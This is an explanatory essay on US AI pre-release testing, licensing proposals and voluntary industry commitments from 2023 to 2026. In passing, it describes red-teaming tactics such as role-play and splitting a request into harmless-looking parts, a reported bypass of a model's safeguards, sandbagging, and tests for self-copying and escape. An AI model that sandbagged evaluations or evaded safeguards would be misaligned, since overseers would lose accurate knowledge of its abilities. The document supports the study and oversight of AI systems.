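# From voluntary red-teaming commitments to mandated AI testing in the United States

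## What pre-release testing is and how far a government can be involved

Pre-release testing, or pre-deployment testing, is the examination of an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its developer offers it to the public or to customers. In the United States, the debate mostly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time, like those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers already test these models themselves, and the disagreement is over the government's role. Since 2023, the federal government has collected promises from companies, ordered them to report their test results, and tested models itself with the developers' consent. Members of Congress have also drafted bills that would make testing compulsory, but none had become law by early December 2026, so most federal testing still depends on the companies'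 agreement.

### Red-teaming and capability evaluation

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model do harm or break its rules. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. A red-teamer might ask again while posing as a chemistry teacher, then split the request into a dozen harmless-looking questions. If either approach works, the company has a weakness to fix before release. Outsiders also find such weaknesses. In 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, according to a company statement that MLex summarised in *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

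The term "red-teaming" comes from security work, where a red team plays the attacker against its own organisation. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, used it more loosely. The order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" (Federal Register, 2023), and the flaws include discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour as well as openings for misuse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that such testing need not involve an attack. Readers therefore learn little from a company's statement that it "red-teamed" a model unless the company also says what its testers tried.

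A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology, as distinct from how it usually behaves. Testers set tasks and score the results. For the most dangerous abilities they cannot set the real task, so they use a stand-in. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives an example involving biological weapons. Nobody can directly check whether an amateur with AI help could build one, but testers can check whether the model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen. How serious a warning a high score gives depends on how well exam scores predict laboratory work, which is a matter of judgement. Testers also cannot run evaluations constantly, so developers set the warning threshold below the level of ability they fear.

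A red team usually attacks the product as customers will get it, with safeguards such as refusals and filters in place. Capability evaluators often want these removed, because a refusal hides whether the model can produce the answer. Developers frequently give federal testers versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

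### What a test can and cannot show

Success on a test is much stronger evidence of what a model can do than failure is of what it can't. If a model breaks into a practice network, testers can conclude that it can break into networks of that kind. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from philosophers, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Testers can observe only performance, and a model may perform poorly for several reasons besides inability.

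Evaluators may miss an ability because they didn't find the right prompt or the right scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). The model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of fixed benchmarks. Or the task may cover only part of the ability. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes a hacking test in which evaluators give the model a known software flaw and see whether it can use the flaw to reach hidden information. This tests whether the model can exploit known flaws, but not whether it can find new ones, which is arguably the more worrying skill.

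*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds on what a model can do and keeping a safety margin. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says current tests are not yet enough to rule out a given harmful capability. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that does research for the federal government, similarly said that red-teaming makes a system "safer" in the areas testers examined, but never simply "safe".

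A clean result means that particular testers with particular tools did not find a problem in the time they had. A government can reasonably hold a model back because of what a test found, but no test can assure it that a model will never do harm. A rule that approves every model that "passes" therefore relies heavily on how hard the testers tried. Circumstances also change after the test, when a developer connects the model to stronger tools or opens it to new users. Even a correct finding has no effect unless someone acts on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts cases where other priorities override accurate results as failures of evaluation. Much therefore depends on who has the power to act on a result, and this is where the legal arrangements differ most.

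### The ladder of government involvement

The arrangements run from a bare promise to a full licence.

| Degree | Who runs the test | Who sees the result | Who may stop a release | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The company, or testers it picks | The company, and others if it chooses to share | The company | Bad publicity; the promise carries no legal penalty of its own |
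| Reporting duty | The company | The company and the government | The company | A legal penalty for withholding results, none for skipping a test |
| Testing by agreement | Government evaluators, in addition to the company | The company and the government | The company | Nothing in law |
| Testing mandate | Whoever the law names: the government, an outside verifier or the company | The company and the regulator | The company, unless the law adds a power to block | A legal penalty |
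| Preclearance | Whoever the approving agency accepts | The company and the approving agency | The government, by withholding approval of that release | The release is unlawful |
| Licensing | Whoever the licence conditions name | The company and the licensing agency | The government, which may also forbid development | Developing or releasing the model is unlawful |

A duty to report test results does not necessarily require a company to run tests. The 2023 order told the Commerce Department to collect test results under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry, and gather information from it, for national defence. Until official guidance on red-teaming existed, a company that had run no tests had no results to report, because the duty covered the results of any red-teaming "that the company has conducted" on listed dangers, including biological weapons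 and the discovery of software vulnerabilities.

When a government tests models by agreement with developers, it learns about them first-hand, but its findings are only advice. NIST reported in May 2026 that its testers had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The announcement describes the resulting product changes as voluntary.

A testing mandate requires a company to undergo the test but not to pass it. Drafters usually go further, though. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, all of which combine compulsory evaluation with a government power to block dangerous models. The SAFE draft would put government evaluators inside the companies, while the other two rely on independent verification organisations.

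A power to block a release is not quite preclearance, because the release goes ahead unless an official acts, whereas under preclearance it waits until the official acts. MONITOR requires approval before release, which is preclearance, though Hashim and colleagues call it a licensing regime. That usage is common, and the two ideas overlap. Preclearance is a decision about one release, whether or not the developer holds a licence. Licensing is the broader rule that nobody may develop or release a model without prior permission, and it can apply before training starts.

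In an audit, an outside party checks whether a company did what a standard, or its own policy, requires. Audits do not belong on the ladder, and an auditor might never examine the model itself. A company with a weak policy can still pass. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 that covers audits, internal controls and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

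The present federal arrangement is formally voluntary, but it is hard to classify. The executive order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Its section 3(c) denies any authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that later that month OpenAI restricted a new model at the administration's request, and Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. A White House official told CNBC, in a story that ChinaTechNews reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*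 (2026), that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' releases. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

### Which models a rule covers

The 2023 order applied to "dual-use foundation models". In outline, these were models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that could be used in many contexts and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order named weapons of mass destruction, automated hacking and the evasion of human control as examples. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. As a stopgap, the order set a threshold that companies could calculate themselves, which was more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, or more than 10^23 for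 models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The June 2026 order uses a narrower category, the "covered frontier model", meaning a model whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. A developer can estimate its computing budget before training begins, but nobody can know how well a model hacks without testing it, so the model has to be evaluated to determine whether the framework even applies. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that companies wanted early clarity about models still in development. Conner noted that by mid-October the administration had still not published the framework.

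### The bodies involved

- NIST is a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. It writes standards and guidance and has no regulatory powers.
- AISI, the US AI Safety Institute, was the testing body that grew up inside NIST after the 2023 order. Since June 2025 its name has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. The UK AI Security Institute is a separate, British body.
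- The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, administers export controls, which are binding. Cybersecurity News (2026) names it as the source of the June 2026 directive that led Anthropic to switch off two models.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency. Its director decides which models count as covered frontier models, a choice that the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) contrasts with giving the job to a civilian body like NIST.
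- Congress can write a testing mandate or a licensing system into federal statute. It can also displace state law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. A Senate draft of September 2026 would do so while letting Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- The states pass their own laws in the meantime. The law firm Pillsbury names New York and California as states that have legislated on frontier models.

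### Timeline, May 2023 to December 2026

Three of the steps below placed binding duties on developers: the 2023 reporting duty, California's statute and the export control directive of June 2026. The reporting duty lapsed when President Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day back in office, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois notes. *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, called the directive the government's "most significant step to date" to restrict access to the most advanced models. The directive barred foreign nationals from using two models but did not require that either be tested. No federal step on the list has legally required a developer to submit a model for testing.

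| Date | Step | Legally binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposes licensing to a Senate panel | No |
| July 2023 | Seven companies promise the White House that they will test models before release | No |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 calls for reports on training and test results | Yes, until January 2025 |
| August 2024 | AISI announces testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | No duty to submit models |
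| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Ends the reporting duty |
| June 2025 | AISI becomes CAISI | No |
| January 2026 | California's frontier-model law, SB 53, takes effect | Yes, as state law; developers must publish safety frameworks and report incidents |
| May 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | No duty to submit models |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 sets up early government access to covered frontier models | No; participation is voluntary |
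| 12 June 2026 | An export control directive takes Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline | Yes, until 30 June 2026 |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign the accord on controls, audits and board oversight | No |
| December 2026 | The accord's first deadlines appear; the SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER proposals are on the table | No; none of the three is law |

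## The case for licensing advanced AI, and the case against it

American companies can normally release a new technology unless a rule forbids it. Licensing would require them to get permission first. In 2023 it was a serious proposal for advanced AI, and those calling for it included two companies that would have needed licenses.

### What its supporters wanted

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for models above some level of capability (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). When Senator John Kennedy asked for specifics, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale and could revoke the licence. The agency would also set tests that a model must pass before deployment, for instance on whether it can copy itself and escape into the wild, and independent experts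 would audit the results. When Senator Mazie Hirono pressed him, Altman said the scheme was for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work), not the models of the day.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, was worried about products already in use. He wanted something like drug approval, with companies required to persuade qualified outsiders that a product's benefits outweigh its harms before releasing it to a hundred million people. Pillsbury lists the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham as supporters of a federal AI agency at that hearing.

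Microsoft endorsed Altman's proposal the following week in *Governing AI*, its blueprint for regulation. The company praised the standards that American developers had set for themselves but thought society should not rely on them, since other developers might be malicious or might underestimate the dangers. It also admitted that developers had sometimes discovered the full extent of a model's abilities only after a controlled release to users.

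*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, makes the most careful version of the argument for licensing. Its contributors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as from universities and think tanks. The paper starts from three properties of frontier models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is released, and models can spread quickly. Licensing acts earlier than ordinary enforcement, which punishes a company after it breaks a rule, when others may already have copied the model.

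The same reasoning supports starting controls during development instead of at release, because thieves can steal a model before its owner publishes it, and companies use models internally before they sell them. American law already has a few rules of this kind. A builder of experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before test flights, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

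But Anderljung and colleagues did not recommend licences for the models of 2023. They thought licensing was suitable only for the riskiest activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and milder rules looked inadequate. By June 2026 the government considered two Anthropic models sensitive enough to restrict through export controls, so it is now easier to argue that there is evidence of possible large-scale harm. People still disagree about whether milder rules have failed.

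On 8 September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework for AI legislation. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the first of its five parts is a licensing system under an independent oversight body. The others cover legal liability for harms, national security, transparency and consumer protection. Microsoft later told Congress, in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, that the framework embraced many of the company's own principles.

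### How a licence would work

Together these documents describe a procedure, though none of them is a statute. Suppose a company plans to train a model larger than any before it.

1. The company works out whether the rule applies. Microsoft suggested starting with the amount of computing used in training and moving to a test of dangerous abilities as soon as someone could define one. The Senate framework would have covered language models like GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, along with "high risk" uses such as face recognition, according to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023).
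2. It applies. Under the Senate framework it would register with the oversight body and submit information about the model, and the body could audit it, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Oversight of AI*. Microsoft's version adds advance notice of large training runs.
3. It meets conditions before and during training. Anderljung and colleagues suggest protection against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before the run begins.
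4. Testers inside and outside the company examine the finished model, and the agency compares the results with its standards. It may allow release, allow release with extra safeguards, or refuse.
5. The company keeps monitoring the model and reporting to the agency. If it breaks the conditions, the agency can fine it or revoke the licence, as financial regulators do with banks.

Microsoft also wanted to require separate licences for operators of large AI data centres. These operators could help a regulator confirm that developers using their machines had permission, and they might also report any computing use that looked like a big training run. This would make an unlicensed project harder to hide, at least inside the United States.

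A licence can cover a company or an activity. Anderljung and colleagues mention this choice only in a footnote, but it matters a good deal in practice. With a company licence, the regulator judges a firm's management and controls, then supervises the firm much as a bank regulator supervises a bank. If every model needs its own licence, licensing amounts to preclearance.

### Muehlhauser's list and the argument over Open Philanthropy

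A month before Altman testified, Muehlhauser (2023) proposed both licensing and testing in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. Luke Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. His fourth idea was a licence to develop frontier models, and his sixth was compulsory testing, some of it by an independent auditor. He also proposed a licence for anyone assembling a large cluster of advanced chips. These proposals were parts of one system, because licences would show the government who was building what, and he thought that security rules, for example, would be hard to apply without licensing.

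The ideas on his list were personal guesses at what would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He wrote that none had received enough scrutiny and that any of them could do more harm than good. He thought that the United States generally over-regulates, but that AI deserved an exception because half of the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome. His first idea, export controls on the models themselves, has come closest to happening, with controls like those on Anthropic's two models in June 2026.

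Muehlhauser disclosed in a footnote that he sat on Anthropic's board, without pay or shares. Such connections became a public controversy that October, when Brendan Bordelon of Politico published *How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington* (2023). He reported that Open Philanthropy, through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Critics in the article feared that the network would draw attention away from present harms like discrimination and promote licensing, to the benefit of leading companies with links to the funder. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy and Horizon rejected the criticism, and Horizon denied that its fellowship existed to advance particular policies.

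The funding was real, but it is weak evidence about whether licensing would work or even why senators took it up. The idea had plenty of support outside this network, though some of its most vocal supporters were companies that would have held the licences, which made it harder to defend.

### Incumbents and open models

A company the size of Google can hire the lawyers, testers and security staff needed to obtain a licence, but a start-up may have to pay for them before it has anything to sell. The regulator will also spend most of its time with a few large firms and may come to see the industry as they do, a problem political scientists call regulatory capture. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator is competent. They suggest subsidies for smaller developers, and cooling-off periods before officials can work for companies they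 regulated.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Such motives are hard to check. Altman told the senators that he had no equity in OpenAI, but that does not show what the company's interests were. The design of a proposal is easier to judge, and Microsoft's deserves some suspicion because the company runs data centres of the kind its blueprint would have licensed, including the one in Iowa where OpenAI developed GPT-4. Microsoft said that developers should have several licensed vendors to choose from and should be free to build their own facilities, but the rule would still have favoured whoever qualified first.

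Open models are harder to license because anyone can download their parameters and run them on their own machines. Once the developer has published the parameters, it cannot vet users or suspend their access, so revoking its licence would achieve very little. A regulator would have to make the right decision before publication. Microsoft's requirement that highly capable models run in licensed data centres seems incompatible with open release.

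For some supporters this was part of the purpose. Anderljung and colleagues quote Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, who wanted a system that kept developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, commented on their paper and disagreed strongly with its direction. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argued that strict licensing would concentrate power in the few organisations with full access to the best models, and that wide access would leave society better able to defend itself.

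Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubted that licences could contain the technology. In *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023), they argued that training costs were falling and the necessary knowledge was already widespread. Bad actors would not apply for a licence, while law-abiding users would come to depend on a handful of approved models, and a flaw in one would affect every product built on it. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred to strengthen defences at the points where an attacker would have to act.

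Much of this disagreement is about how long licensing can delay the spread of dangerous abilities. If only a few very rich companies can build a model with such an ability, licensing them may give others enough time to prepare. The delay will be short if open developers or foreign rivals can match the leaders within months, and the country will still bear the burden of the licensing system. Narayanan and Kapoor are surely right that licences cannot keep a technology scarce forever, but supporters only need them to delay its spread. The two programmes are also compatible, since Anderljung and colleagues themselves want synthetic DNA companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences, which is the type of defence that Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

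### Whether an agency could run the system

Supporters of licensing acknowledged that it would be hard to define which models should need a license. Anderljung and colleagues say that their definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a regulation. Microsoft calls computing power an imperfect measure that is unlikely to last, because better algorithms achieve more with less of it. A capability threshold can become just as outdated. For example, a rule covering every model at the level of GPT-4 would now apply to many ordinary products.

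Licences for development face another difficulty, which follows from the argument for them. If nobody can predict what a model will be able to do, an official reading an application before training can't either, and can judge only the applicant. This is probably why the conditions suggested for that stage concern security and record-keeping. These conditions are useful, but the most important question, what the model can do, has to wait until the model exists.

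At that point the agency must rely on tests, and in 2023 Anderljung and colleagues thought no robust and comprehensive set of tests for dangerous abilities existed. The comparison with medicines is therefore less reassuring than Marcus made it sound. An AI regulator has to infer from tests what millions of users might do with a model, whereas a drug regulator can look at what happened to patients in a trial.

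The agency would also need qualified staff. After Altman described his plan, Senator Kennedy asked whether Altman himself would be qualified to administer the rules, according to Hendrix. Altman replied that he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. The exchange was lighthearted, but it illustrates the problem, since the people who understood frontier models best mostly worked for the companies that built them. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator with too little expertise is easier to capture and less able to enforce its rules.

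*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), by Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues, a group led from Stanford, examines licensing alongside disclosure, registration and auditing. It argues that a rule can fail to solve the problem that prompted it, or can damage another public goal, and that legislators should check whether a proposal is technically and institutionally feasible before adopting it. For instance, a single AI regulator could end up with powers that overlap or conflict with those of agencies that already oversee AI in their own fields.

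IBM took a similar position at the May 2023 hearing. Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy and trust officer, urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She thought existing agencies could act at once, whereas setting up a new one might cause delays. Hirono was unconvinced, because the same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud, and regulators writing rules about uses would have trouble telling in advance which it will be. Senator Chris Coons pointed out that the existing agencies lacked money and many of the necessary powers, and Montgomery agreed.

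Weak agencies are a problem for every compulsory scheme, including a duty to test, but the problem is worse under licensing because a slow or unsure agency delays a model's release. Supporters see this as the main advantage of licensing, because an uncertain regulator errs on the side of caution. Critics see it as a strong reason not to give licensing power to an agency that has never evaluated a model.

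### What became of the proposals in Congress

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). No licensing law followed, and he and Hawley later introduced a bill centered on mandatory testing instead. Under the U.S. Senate text, deploying a model without complying would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

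In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, and a bipartisan group of four colleagues introduced a narrower plan, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to review models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers before deployment. The review would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and publishing an open model would have counted as deployment.

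The drafters had evidently noticed some of the objections. The bill required the office to have staff with expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, and let it hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules. At least every two years, the Commerce Secretary would propose a new definition of the covered models if needed. The bill also stated that new requirements should not keep new companies out, but that statement alone would not lower anyone's costs. Romney introduced the bill on 19 December, and it lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

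The strictest current proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, goes well beyond the licences proposed in 2023. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, unveiled it on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans to the department before building a system and get its approval before deploying it publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would in effect require a licence for the advanced AI it did not ban. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

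The line between licensed and banned AI may be awkwardly placed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people would call that general intelligence, and a prosecutor could argue that some existing models qualify. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans "precursor" traits, including the capacity to deceive humans or to help design biological weapons. A developer might not know that a model had such a trait until after training it.

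Some employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the bill. Other people who worry about the same dangers have not endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it had not become law by early December. Casar has since emphasized a narrower measure, and in November he described a ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

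## The case for voluntary promises, from the 2023 commitments to the 2026 accord

On 21 July 2023, about nine weeks after Sam Altman proposed licensing to the Senate, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their next models before release. No law or agency rule required them to. In September 2026, President Trump obtained a second set of promises from six companies, five of which had signed the first. The two administrations disagreed about much else in AI policy, but both chose voluntary promises, and they had some decent reasons.

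### Why a government might settle for a promise

The most obvious reason for using voluntary promises is speed, since a president can agree a text with a few chief executives in weeks, whereas a bill has to get through two chambers. The Biden administration presented the promises as an interim measure. In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), officials described companies taking steps "now" while the administration worked urgently on regulation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the fullest study of how the companies behaved afterwards, reports that the signatories intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic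 risks, also supported the promises as a first step, and in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* it hoped they would set the stage for binding ones.

Promises are also easier to change than laws, which matters when nobody is sure how to test a model. A company that has only promised to test for biological risks can replace its test next week. If Congress had passed a law in 2023 requiring every developer to run a particular test on biological weapons, the test might have become too easy for the best models within a year or two, or its questions might have leaked into their training data. Developers would have had to keep running a useless test until Congress amended the law.

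Wang and colleagues add that voluntary promises let companies try different ways of meeting them and pursue aims other than reducing legal risk. A company that faces fines, by contrast, has a reason to run only the tests on the official list, since an alarming result might become evidence against it. The same promise can also work in several countries with different legal systems, as with the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

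President Trump made a cruder argument about expertise when he announced the 2026 accord. He told reporters that frontier models are very complex and hard for an outsider to "get into" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The difficulty of staffing a licensing agency suggests he is partly right. But his argument is a much stronger reason to let the companies run the tests than to let them decide what to do about the results.

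House Speaker Mike Johnson said at the same event that consensus in Congress was "elusive" and that technical progress had made the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI obsolete. Two years earlier, MIT Technology Review had published Melissa Heikkilä's first-anniversary review of the 2023 promises, *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year*. In it, Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley, said that without a comprehensive federal law, the best the United States could do was to demand that companies follow through. This argument treats promises as a second-best option, and it is probably the most persuasive argument for them.

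Voluntary promises can outlast rules. President Trump ended the duty to report test results when he revoked Executive Order 14110, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody undid the 2023 commitments. This is a real advantage in a country where a new president can revoke an executive order on inauguration day, although there is also no need to revoke commitments that nobody enforces.

The weaknesses mostly follow from these strengths. A company can decline to sign, sign and do nothing, keep only the easy promises, or act in ways that no outsider can check. Wang and colleagues worry that a public promise may give the illusion of action when a company has changed nothing. They add that even well-meaning companies may struggle, because some measures need suppliers and rivals to act together, and a voluntary scheme is less likely to shift a whole market. For example, a company that delays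 a release by two months for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

The argument that voluntary promises are faster than legislation was also stronger in 2023 than it is now. Promises were a sensible stopgap for the months before regulation arrived, but by December 2026 they had been used in its place for more than three years. That is long enough for Congress to write a statute if it wants one.

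### The eight promises of 2023

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, after launching its own AI product, which brought the total to 16. They agreed to:

1. red-team their models, using both their own staff and outsiders;
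2. share information about risks, dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards with other companies and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights (a model's parameters, which are all that a thief would need to run it);
4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for instance by paying rewards;
5. develop ways for people to tell when audio or images come from AI;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and which uses are appropriate;
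7. do research on risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. One can find out whether a company pays rewards for reported flaws, but it is harder to say when a company has done enough to "advance privacy", part of the seventh promise.

The first promise concerns pre-release testing. The White House published the agreed text as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and it covered every major public release of a new model within the scope of the commitments. The companies agreed to bring in independent experts and to pay particular attention to whether a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with hacking, control physical systems, copy itself, or harm society, for example through discrimination.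 They also acknowledged that testing was an open area of research and promised to advance it.

That list was fairly demanding for 2023, but the companies could still choose the testers and decide how long to give them. They also made no promise about what result would stop a release, so a company could find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still have met its red-teaming commitment.

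The July 2023 commitments applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* noted at the time that this excluded every model then available. There was a reasonable case for the limit, because millions of people were already using the existing models, and the unknown dangers presumably lay in the next ones. But it also excluded new models that only matched the leading ones. A company could train its first model as capable as GPT-4, with no experience of handling anything like it, and the commitments would not require it to run any tests. The wording also left unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day of a model's release. If it meant the day of release, the commitments would have covered only a model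 that was the most powerful in the world when it came out.

When the eight new companies joined in September, the White House changed the scope of the commitments to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This made more sense for companies like Adobe, which might never lead the industry but would still release new models. But it excluded a company's second-best model, however dangerous. A cheaper model that approached the flagship's abilities and reached many more users would not have counted.

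### The DEF CON exercise

The White House also supported a public test. In August 2023 visitors to DEF CON, an annual hackers' convention in Las Vegas, spent two and a half days trying to make chatbots misbehave. According to the organisers' report, *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge: Transparency Report* (2024), about 2,200 people took part and held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models. Each participant had 50 minutes and could choose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, make a false claim about a historical event or accept bad arithmetic. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI.

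The exercise reflected well on voluntary cooperation. Eight competing developers let strangers attack their products at the same event, though no law required it, and few companies could have gathered such a varied group of testers on their own. A crowd is well suited to finding embarrassing or biased answers and ways to persuade a model to break its rules. But 50 minutes is too short to find out whether a model can help a trained biologist make a pathogen, and a convention hall is a poor place to test that. The exercise revealed little about the dangers the companies themselves ranked highest, or about what models could do before their release.

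### How well the companies kept their word

The White House did not assign anyone to check whether the companies kept their 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues treat this as the central design flaw, since the promises were public but nobody had to show the public what followed. A year later, Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarks (hidden marks that identify AI-made content) and safety research, but less on information-sharing, outside reporting of flaws and public reports. Four of the signatories, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for work on safety.

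Wang and colleagues then scored all 16 companies. They turned short excerpts from the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven per promise. Red-teaming had three: whether the company tested internally, whether it used outside testers and whether the tests covered all the listed risks. The researchers collected material each company had published by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, product policies and blog posts, and ignored leaks and press coverage. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

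Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole group discussed the rest. The researchers blame many of the disagreements on vague wording in the commitments. If two careful people disagreed this often about the same documents, the companies can't have known exactly what they had promised either.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta both got 67%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspect the gap arose because the commitments fitted the first group's business better.

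The averages conceal large differences between indicators.

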